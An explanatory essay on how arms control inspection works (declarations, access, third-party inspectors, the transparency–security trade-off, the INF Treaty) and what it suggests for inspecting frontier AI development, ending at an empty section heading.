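# Independent inspection agencies for arms control and for AI

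## What inspection is for and who can carry it out

Arms control inspectors visit sites to check whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit or give up a weapon. They may count missiles at a base or take samples at a chemical plant. Their work is part of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification in nearly the same way. States have run such inspections for more than sixty years, and some researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence.

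Two rivals may both be better off if neither tests a new weapon than if both do, but each would be worst off if it stopped while the other carried on in secret. A promise does not remove that danger, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Each side therefore needs inspections to check that the other has stopped. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) disputes "trust but verify", the proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous. It argues that parties verify because they do not trust each other, and that trust may come later if the checks go well.

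Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. In January 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year on its territory, while the United States was speaking of ten to twelve, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The treaty of that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each side could watch for the banned tests with its national technical means, that is, its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, so neither had to admit inspectors.

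Inspection is useful even when nobody cheats. A government thinking of breaking the rules cannot know how long it would go unnoticed, so even an imperfect system discourages some breaches. Inspection also gives an honest government a way to prove that it is complying. For a system to be good enough, UNIDIR requires only a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. In its handbook, UNIDIR also warns that a cheat may welcome inspectors in the hope of being declared compliant.

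### From declaration to response

Six steps lead from a state's promise to action on a breach: declaration, access, evidence, finding, report and response. Verification covers the first five steps. The response is enforcement, which is usually carried out by someone other than the inspectors.

A declaration is a party's own account of what it holds and where. UNIDIR gives the example of a state that declares 35,000 troops under a treaty requiring a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. Each later declaration should show the cut. Even this simple requirement needs careful drafting. If the 10 per cent refers to the original figure, the state must end with 17,500 troops; if it refers to the previous year's figure, the state must end with about 20,700. Treaties carry long lists of definitions partly to keep an honest party and a suspicious neighbour from reading the same number in two ways.

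Inspectors then need access to the places on the list, and sometimes to places that are not on it. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the host knows, while short-notice inspections leave the host less time to hide things. A party requests a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a breach, so the request amounts to an accusation. Few states let inspectors go anywhere at any time. South Africa did in the 1990s, after it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but the rules normally fix the area, the hours and the equipment. Hosts have a legitimate reason to want these limits, because an inspector who comes to count one kind of missile will see whatever else is on the base. Access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. The usual response is managed access, in which the host may cover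 equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty, or switch off certain computers, while the inspectors look at the rest.

The evidence may be a count, a photograph, a soil sample or a broken seal. Negotiators sometimes choose a tool because of what it cannot detect. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to learn which type of missile was inside, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal its design.

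A finding is the judgement that inspectors draw from the evidence, and it has to cover both whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is much harder to establish. Until 1991 nuclear inspectors mostly checked declared material in declared facilities. Then the discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq showed that a state could run such a programme alongside its declared sites. No system gives certainty about correctness or completeness. Mayhew and colleagues describe the usual standard, "sufficient confidence", as political rather than technical, because it depends on what the parties stand to lose. A hidden tenth of an arsenal matters less when the arsenal is 4,000 warheads than when it is 100, since a small force leaves less margin for error. If every state had agreed to give up all its warheads, one or two hidden ones could change the strategic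 balance.

The inspectors report their finding to the body that sent them and to the inspected state. Parts of the report may stay confidential to protect commercial or military secrets. Governments then decide whether to call the matter a breach. A panel of government experts wrote in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008) that international bodies may verify compliance, but states have the final responsibility for assessing it. Some governments closely guard their right to make that assessment. In the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States insisted that the treaty's organisation should not vote on whether a party was complying (Dorn and Scott 2000).

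The response to a detected violation may be a protest, sanctions, withdrawal from the treaty or, rarely, force. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not also fear consequences larger than the gain. Let p be the chance of detection, G the violator's gain if nobody notices and L its loss if somebody does. Cheating benefits the violator on average as long as (1 − p)G is larger than pL. If the loss is three times the gain, a one-in-four chance of detection removes the advantage. But if the other side merely goes back to building the weapons it had given up, L is close to zero and cheating is worthwhile even when detection is nearly certain. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes Iklé's summary of how this looks to the cheater: "heads you lose, tails we're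 even". Raising L is up to governments, since better inspectors can only raise p.

### Three kinds of inspector

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) sorts the inspectors in a database of treaties by whom they work for: the parties themselves, a body that the agreement creates, or an existing outside body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to the same database.

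In party-on-party inspection, the parties send their own people to check each other. This is the most common arrangement, and it is nearly universal between two states. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left in case it carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

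The parties may instead create a new body in the agreement itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which began work when the convention came into force in 1997. The OPCW checks that members destroy their chemical weapons, and it inspects industrial plants that could make new ones.

Or they may delegate the task to an existing body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal to share civil nuclear technology. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, its parties without nuclear weapons had to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year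 at more than 1,300 facilities. Delegation has left it with a narrower role than the OPCW's. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the OPCW's members and staff can take up any question about their convention, whereas many questions about the NPT are reserved for its parties, who discuss them at their own review meetings.

The OPCW and the IAEA are third-party inspectors, which means they inspect on behalf of the parties without belonging to any of them. They are not free of politics, because member governments fund and oversee them and every inspector is a citizen of some country.

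The UN commissions for Iraq fit this scheme badly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to work on this alongside the IAEA, and in 1999 replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Like the OPCW, these were new bodies with a single job. But the Council imposed the terms on a defeated Iraq, so the commissions are a poor guide to what a state would accept voluntarily.

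### Credibility and political acceptability

Credibility is how much those who rely on an inspector's findings believe them, whether the news is good or bad. Political acceptability is how willing the inspected party and those who must act on the findings are to let the inspector do the work.

If an inspector reports no breach, the inspected party's rivals will wonder what the inspector missed. If it reports one, the accused, its friends and governments that would rather not have to act will doubt the finding. The United States faced doubts of the second kind in the Reagan years, when it accused Moscow and the forces it backed of waging chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair. Roberts writes that many American allies came away thinking that Washington could not keep its evidence straight, though he adds that some countries must find it easier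 to dispute evidence than to join in penalties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a neutral secretariat's findings to be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That is plausible, but counting who inspects under which treaty cannot establish who believed the results.

Credibility and acceptability conflict when the inspected party is comfortable with an inspector for the same reason that its rival is not. This happened during the drafting of the NPT in the 1960s. West Germany and Italy already had inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries, and did not want inspectors from the IAEA, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union insisted on the IAEA, presumably because Euratom inspections in West Germany looked to Moscow like allies checking one of their own. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls that the dispute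 held up the article on inspection for years and that one American draft left it out. Bunn was not a detached observer, since he had led the American side in the informal talks on the question, but Hughes (1967), in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, an intelligence note from the time, described the same dispute.

An American official in Washington found the way out in an analogy with company accounts. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic work, as a company's bookkeepers do, and the IAEA would periodically check that it was adequate, as outside accountants do. The Euratom governments at first could not agree on the idea. In Geneva, Bunn and the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev discussed it on walks in the mountains, and their small working group produced a text. Neither delegation had authority to depart from its instructions, so each reported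 the draft to its capital as the other side's. The final article requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", and does not mention Euratom. The Euratom members that signed still delayed ratification until they had negotiated detailed inspection standards they could accept.

Neutrality alone does not make an inspector acceptable to everyone. TIME's *Russia* reported that Moscow had been willing to accept a single neutral administrator for a test ban, but in 1961 it demanded a committee of one Communist, one Westerner and one neutral, who would have to act unanimously. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, was quoted as vowing "never again" to be "caught with a neutral". The grievance was against Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, whom Nikita Khrushchev blamed for the loss of Soviet influence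 in the Congo. The committee would have suited the Soviet Union, whose side could have vetoed any inspection that looked likely to find something, but it would not have reassured other countries.

### Basic AI terms

In proposals for AI inspection, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier AI means these models and the companies that build them. Developers train a model by having a computer work through enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model's outputs improve. Those numbers, called weights, form a very large file, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months and many thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once.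 Companies keep the chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Inspectors can count chips and satellites can photograph data centres, but someone can send weights out of a country over an ordinary network connection.

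## Why rivals might let a third party inspect

Two states that agree to limit a weapon nearly always check each other with their own people. The theoretical case for using a third party starts with the secrets those people would see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such secrets are the main obstacle to arms control. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or 2.2 per cent of its output. They ask why rivals rarely negotiate the settlement that an arms race would lead to, when doing so could in principle save them the money.

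Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state that wants to prove its restraint can open its bases and factories. That leaves the question of why states refuse such access.

### Two requirements for a deal

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In every period the two states divide a disputed stake worth 1, and B decides whether to invest secretly in new weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone sees the weapons and B can demand a larger share from then on. A can respond to B's arming, or to the fear of it, with "costly conflict", which covers war, sanctions and a matching build-up. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, in which case A must rely on its national technical means.

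| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight each side gives to the next period compared with this one (less than 1) |
| 1/(1 − δ) | The total value of the stake over all periods |
| k | What one period of arming costs B |
| λ | The chance that one period of arming succeeds |
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded; higher when B is open |
| Wᴮ(armed) | What B can expect from conflict once it has the new weapons |
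| Wᴬ(open), Wᴮ(open) | What each side can expect from conflict if B is still unarmed and open to monitoring |
| Nᴮ | What B can expect if it is closed and there is no deal |
| Vᴬ, Vᴮ | What each side can expect after A catches B cheating and the deal collapses |
| S | The surplus from a deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Vᴬ − Vᴮ |

A "closed deal", one without inspections, is possible only if B would rather keep it than cheat. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition:

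δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wᴮ(armed) − Vᴮ]

The right side is B's temptation to arm. Arming costs k now and, with probability λ, strengthens B's position in the next period. The left side is the punishment for arming. S is the most that A can offer B for complying without ending up worse off than with no deal. B loses S if the arming succeeds, since the weapons are then visible, or if it fails and A detects the attempt, so the probability of losing it is λ + (1 − λ)τ. The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

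If A's satellites and spies cannot reach that minimum, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. An "open deal" of this kind has to meet the same inequality, but the values of Vᴬ and Vᴮ may change. In a closed deal they are what each side would get with no deal at all. In an open deal A may do better by attacking while it still has the benefit of access, and then Vᴬ and Vᴮ become Wᴬ(open) and Wᴮ(open). Proposition 3 adds a second inequality:

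1 + δWᴬ(open) − k + δ[λWᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)Nᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

This inequality is the security requirement. The 1 is the current period's stake, which the two sides have already split before B could break the deal. A must then expect at least Wᴬ(open) from the deal, or it will use what the inspectors have learned and attack. B must expect at least what it could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, which is the rest of the left side. If the two claims add up to more than the stake is worth, no division satisfies both. Each extra secret the inspectors learn raises Wᴬ(open), so the inequality limits how much access they can have.

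A deal fails when the minimum access A needs to detect cheating exceeds the maximum B will allow. This can happen even when both sides want the agreement and would be better off under it than in a conflict. A cannot bind itself not to exploit what it learns, so B refuses the access, and A then cannot tell whether B is cheating.

Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible when access reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. If A can see everything, B gains no more by arming under a deal than by arming without one, because A notices immediately and responds just as fast. The deal also saves both sides the cost of arming. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, since B also risks losing those savings if it cheats.

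### How well the model fits the record

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without providing for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly call up conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. Britain resisted inspection because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspectors would have shown France how little Britain's guarantee of French security was worth.

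The superpowers faced the same difficulty in 1964, when they discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers. The American proposal called for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials had privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The later SALT I agreement resembled the proposed freeze but relied on satellites for verification, which had improved greatly by then. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could be used to count them but not the missiles.

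The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Under the first, inspectors would visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large and slow to operate. Under the second, they could need to visit many military bases, because the work is quick and looks like conventional explosives testing. A secretive government also has more to lose from each visit than one with a free press and civilian-owned factories.

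Arms control is especially difficult for technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a possible race to build AI far more capable than people, concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed for this reason, but it is more hopeful about an agreement limited to such superintelligent systems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI by considering what else each check would disclose.

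The historical cases fit the model well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other factors were involved in each. They point out that the three arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better inspection system could have prevented. Their appendix notes that the Soviet Union also objected to the 1964 freeze because it would have left the country behind in numbers of weapons. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that rivals have to be willing to strike some bargain before it matters whether they could verify it, and each wants the bargain that favours its own side.

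### The third party as a filter

Near the end of their paper, Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should ease the trade-off: better sensors, more open societies, and a third-party monitor. The monitor would get all the access it needed but reveal only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because A gets its assurance and B keeps its secrets. In practice, they write, it works only if both sides trust the monitor to be able and willing to do its duty. A state may suspect the monitor of partiality and doubt that it would report cheating. Or a state may fear that its adversary will penetrate the monitor and obtain confidential information, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM in Iraq.

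An example shows how much these two doubts matter. Coe and Vaynman give no numbers and their equations contain no third party, so the figures are illustrative, as are two added quantities, s for leakage and q for candour. Let δ be 0.9, which makes the stake worth 10 over all periods. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. B could expect 4 from a conflict without the new weapons and 8 with them, while A could expect 5 as long as B has not armed. Without access, A detects nothing.

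Without a deal, A and B end in conflict. B can expect about 4.79 from arming in peacetime, and A will not accept less than its 5. Together, these exceed the 9.64 that remains after the expected cost of B's arming. Conflict leaves the two with a total of 9 out of a possible 10, so a deal would create a surplus of 1.

Now suppose inspectors detect an attempt to arm with probability τ, and the secrets A learns through the inspections shift sτ of war value from B to A. A's war value rises to 5 + sτ and B's falls to 4 − sτ. The first inequality becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62 + 0.18sτ, which simplifies to τ ≥ 0.611 + 0.25sτ. The second becomes 9.72 + 0.9sτ ≤ 10, or sτ ≤ 0.311.

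If A sends its own inspectors and they report everything they see, s is 1. They would need a detection chance of at least 0.81, but B cannot safely allow more than 0.31, so there is no deal, although both sides would gain from one. If a third party inspects instead and only three-tenths of what it sees reaches A, s is 0.3. It needs a detection chance of about 0.66, and B could safely give it complete access. In this example, a deal is possible as long as s is below roughly 0.45.

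The third party's candour matters in the same way. Suppose it finds cheating with probability τ but reports only a share q of its discoveries. A then learns of cheating with probability qτ, while the risk to B's secrets still depends on the full τ. Even with complete access, the discreet third party must report at least about 69 per cent of its discoveries (0.611 + 0.075) for the deal to hold.

| Inspector | s | q | τ needed | Highest safe τ | Deal possible? |
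|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | No |
| Discreet third party | 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, reporting 80 per cent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, reporting 60 per cent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Above 1 | 1 | No |

The values that count are the ones the two governments believe. B cares mostly about s and A about q, so an inspector that reassures one may alarm the other, as in the dispute over Euratom.

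Some evidence suggests that real third parties leak enough information, or that states think they do, for the trade-off to persist. Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain the 2015 nuclear deal that the United States and others reached with Iran, under which the IAEA carried out inspections. The deal provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future war. If Iran had fully trusted the IAEA to keep such information from the United States, it would have had much less reason to exclude the bases.

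Pairs of states rarely use third parties, which supports the same conclusion. They may doubt that a third party would filter out their secrets, or they may have found a simpler filter. Under the INF Treaty, the coarse X-ray image partly served the purpose of a discreet third party, without either superpower having to trust outside staff. But technology does not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI may improve both monitoring and espionage, in which case greater transparency would also bring greater danger.

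A body that reports only "complying" or "not complying" will have difficulty when it finds a violation. A rival that trusts the inspectors may be satisfied with "complying", but "not complying" is an accusation, and governments that have to impose sanctions will ask to see the evidence, as American allies did in the Yellow Rain affair. The more evidence the inspectors show them, the less they protect the inspected party's sensitive information.

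Confidentiality can also help governments share evidence of cheating. A government may know from a spy or an intercepted call that another state is cheating, but keep quiet because publishing the proof would expose the source. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that an international organisation with an effective confidentiality system can receive such intelligence and use it without publishing the details. Rivals that check each other directly have no such organisation to share it with. The drawback is that the organisation comes to depend on governments that choose what to pass on, and the accused state may say that it is working for those governments.

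### Numbers, cost and pride

Apart from concerns about secrets, states in a large treaty have reason to delegate because a common inspector needs to make far fewer inspections. Two states that check each other need two sets of inspections, one in each direction. Ten states would need ninety, and 190, roughly the membership of the NPT, would need nearly 36,000. A single agency inspects each member once and reports to the rest. Each host also receives one team instead of 189, which should give spies fewer chances to get in.

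*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) explains why some treaties have no central inspectors. In her theory, this depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach, and whether the victims can easily notice the breach and tell who is responsible. Under trade agreements the victims are mostly companies, which soon notice when a foreign market closes to them. They complain to their own governments, which take the case to the World Trade Organization, so the organisation does not need to look for breaches itself. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened to them, but the abuser is often their own government, and campaign groups have to make the facts public.

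Arms control differs on the second count. The victims of a breach are other states, which badly want to know about it, but a hidden weapons programme does not affect them until it is far advanced. Dai notes that they would not normally feel a breach of the NPT unless the cheat tested a bomb. People inside the country may not know either; South Africa kept its nuclear activity largely out of public view for twenty years. When states want the information and nobody can easily supply it, Dai expects them either to monitor one another or to pay an organisation to do it, and the organisation becomes more attractive as membership grows.

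Inspections are also hard to fund, because every member benefits from them whether or not it contributes. Dai answers that a few states may care enough to pay most of the cost. Her examples are the NPT and the International Monetary Fund, which checks on borrowers' economic policies partly because creditor governments want their money back.

Dai's theory explains the IAEA better than it would explain an inspectorate serving two great powers. Two parties would duplicate hardly any of each other's inspections, and either could afford its own inspectors. The case for a third party would then have to rest on the filter, on pride, or on whether other governments would believe its findings.

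Pride also appears in the documents, though it is harder to measure than cost. A Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 stated that inspections carried out before disarmament was complete could harm national security and become "a kind of foreign patronage". An American paper of 1963 listed the leadership's dislike of any alternative authority on Soviet territory as a secondary Soviet concern. A rival's officers walking through a base look like victors, but a government can present inspections by an agency it belongs to as part of its own obligations, under rules that apply to every member. Routine visits to every member also don't imply that the host is under suspicion.

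A third party, however, would only partly have met the Soviet complaint. The 1963 paper describes an objection to any outside authority, which would include an international agency. Coe and Vaynman, who found both documents, think the military worry mattered more. They point out that in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, where inspection did not threaten its other military secrets. Their view seems right about what the Soviet government would refuse, but pride may still affect which of several acceptable inspectors a government prefers.

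### Does the third party have to be neutral?

Governments usually ask for an outsider who favours neither side. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) makes a well-known argument that neutrality does not make a mediator easier to believe. In its model, player 1 holds something that player 2 may be willing to fight for. Player 1 can make an offer to avoid a war but does not know how much is enough. A mediator has some information about player 2's resolve and can pass it on to player 1.

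Player 1 offers less if the mediator reports that player 2 is weak, which raises the risk of war, and more if it reports that player 2 is strong, which lowers the risk. A mediator that cares only about peace therefore has a reason to say "strong" whatever it has learned. Player 1 knows this and ignores the message. The temptation to lie is large. With the values Kydd uses for his diagrams, his formulas give a 20 per cent chance of war after an honest report of weakness and about 3 per cent after a false report of strength.

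Player 1 will believe a mediator that wants player 1 to do well. Such a mediator would gladly have said that the opponent was weak, so its warning that the opponent is strong is credible. With the same values, the mediator must care about player 1's share at least 0.78 times as much as player 1 does, but no more than about 1.4 times as much. Above that, it would urge player 1 to hold out even against player 1's own interest.

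Kydd compares two envoys with similar messages. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent word to the Argentine junta that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and General Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while other Russians were warning Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms, and in Kydd's reading he believed the warning because Russia was on his side. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia was no longer aligned with Serbia and the threat of invasion mattered little. He also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers allied with the mediator did worse than other challengers, as Kydd's model would predict. But many of those mediators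 were great powers that could bribe or threaten their allies, so the allies may have conceded for that reason rather than because they believed the mediator.

Kydd's argument is about mediators, and it is weaker for inspectors because the two jobs differ. A mediator offers an opinion about somebody's intentions, which the listener cannot check, while an inspector can produce a seal, a photograph or a sample, and a second laboratory can retest the sample. Kydd observes that a mediator who relied on what the parties said about their own resolve would add little, since each would bluff to the mediator as readily as to its opponent. Inspectors also start from the parties' declarations, but their job is to gather evidence beyond them.

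An inspector can still be tempted to lie to keep the peace, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. One who only wants to preserve a treaty has a reason to call a suspicious result inconclusive. The monitoring side will realise this and discount a finding of compliance, just as player 1 discounts what the peace-loving mediator says. In terms of the earlier example, this inspector has a low q even though it favours neither side.

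Sanchez and Urpelainen (2014), in *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions*, reach a similar conclusion about treaty monitors. In their model, monitors can neglect their work or collude with the state they are watching. Their opening example is the illegal export of hazardous waste from Italy, where criminal networks bribe or blackmail the people meant to check shipments. They also find that a monitor who values cooperation will hide a breach if it expects the punishment to wreck that cooperation. Ruthless sanctions can therefore make monitoring worse, which complicates Iklé's 1960 case for large penalties. In the model, monitors who care about the treaty's purpose generally do better than neutral bureaucrats, as long as exposing a breach seems unlikely to destroy what they care about.

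Rivals should not necessarily hire a biased inspector, because Kydd's mediator needs the confidence of one listener, while an arms control inspector needs the confidence of at least two. A would be most likely to believe a report that B was complying if it came from an inspector inclined to suspect B. But B, and the governments that would have to act against B, would be most likely to believe a report that B was cheating if it came from an inspector inclined to defend B. No inspector can have both biases, and B might never admit one who plainly favoured A.

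A later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), comes closer to the inspector's problem. It considers mediators who try to persuade two parties that they can trust each other. Here a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one that wants only cooperation. A mediator can succeed if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and is not too averse to conflict. These results assume a single encounter and a mediator that does not value honesty for its own sake. An inspectorate that returns every year has another reason to report accurately, because it could lose its reputation, but staff who dread the crisis after an unfavourable report will still be tempted to soften it.

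## When the parties inspect each other

A government that sends its own inspectors need not worry that an outside agency has softened the report, because the inspectors answer only to that government. They can plan a visit using secret intelligence that the government would not share with an international body, and analysts at home can compare their findings with satellite pictures. A country with large intelligence services may learn less from a third party's report than it could find out for itself.

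The host may prefer the arrangement too. It knows whose officers are coming and which secrets they would most like to learn, and it can bargain with a single government over each building and instrument. It also gets access in return, so if American officers may count warheads at a Russian base, Russian officers may count them at an American one. This exchange restrains both sides, because a government that demands very intrusive inspections must accept them at home, and one that turns inspectors away can expect its own inspectors to be turned away. An international agency has no bases to close in response, so it has to ask governments for help when a host obstructs it.

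These advantages are greatest for two states of similar strength that hold the same kind of weapon. They shrink if one side has far more to hide, or if other governments also need to believe the result.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. One part of the database splits treaties into "verified compliance mechanisms", or separate provisions for checking compliance, so a single treaty can contribute several. For each mechanism, the coders recorded who inspects and whether the inspectors may look around an area or only examine particular items. They also recorded whether the check was meant to confirm a first declaration, an updated declaration or a completed reduction, or to answer a challenge.

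The database contains 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. The following breakdown is based on Chennery and colleagues' figures. "Institution" covers both bodies that a treaty created and existing bodies that took on the job.

| Mechanisms | Party-on-party | Institution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| In multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |
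| For challenge verification only | 4 | 9 | 13 |

In bilateral agreements, the two states inspect each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, institutions run about 47 per cent of the mechanisms and the parties run the rest themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues say 31, and neither group explains the difference. It does not affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms.

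Chennery and colleagues infer from the last row of the table that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that two states that may each make a fixed number of short-notice visits a year can inspect a suspicious base without accusing anyone, so they have little need for a separate challenge procedure. The data also record what treaties provide for, so a right to a challenge inspection counts the same whether or not anyone has used it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect's patron is a great power.

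The figures also don't show that institutions work better, because the coders did not record whether a mechanism caught a violation or whether anyone believed its findings. The number of parties largely determines who inspects, and treaties with many parties differ from treaties with two in other ways. For example, all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, are in bilateral agreements, as are all seven bans on concealment. When a superpower's own inspectors do well, satellites are part of the reason. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent cases, because a treaty with many kinds of inspection is counted many times.

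*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how much verification they provide. The three highest scores went to treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other: START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (59), its successor New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The 2015 Iran deal, under which the IAEA inspected, scored 49. Wan and colleagues think the superpower treaties did well because the two sides had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks. These treaties came top even though the score gives some credit for independent inspectors, but Wan and colleagues chose to give independence less weight than the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

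Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures of verification under the INF Treaty, START I, New START or the IAEA's strongest system, which gives inspectors more scope to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA's earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed such sites. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, but it suggests that the amount of access matters more than whose inspectors have it.

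### How the INF Treaty limited access

The missiles in the INF talks were harder for satellites to track than missiles in fixed silos, because they were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles.

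The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would not cover. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials then began to consider what hosting such inspections would involve. Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Some outside experts who normally supported arms control were also alarmed, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all. American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal.

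In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less. It proposed intrusive inspection at only one missile factory on each side, with a sensor at the gate to identify banned missiles. By then, political leaders in Moscow had concluded that the armed forces were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, so visits might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power. The two sides still argued about verification until the last stages of the talks, after they had agreed which missiles to ban.

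The treaty came into force in June 1988. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* sets out how the inspections worked:

1. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles and compared the total with its declaration.
2. They watched the other side destroy the missiles, mostly by blowing them up and burning the stages or by cutting them in half. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 by June 1991.
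3. They could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years. The sites included American bases in five West European countries.
4. Resident inspectors stayed at Votkinsk and at the plant in Utah to make sure that production did not start again.

Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it also assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage looked very much like that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could have told the two apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned how the newer missile was built. The coarse X-ray image at the gate showed them enough to distinguish the missiles without revealing the SS-25's design. In Utah, Soviet inspectors watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles.

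Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They could tolerate that risk partly because each kept thousands of long-range warheads outside the treaty. The treaty also banned the whole class of missile, so a single SS-20 seen anywhere after the deadline would have proved a breach without a full count.

### Why Britain refused inspection between the wars

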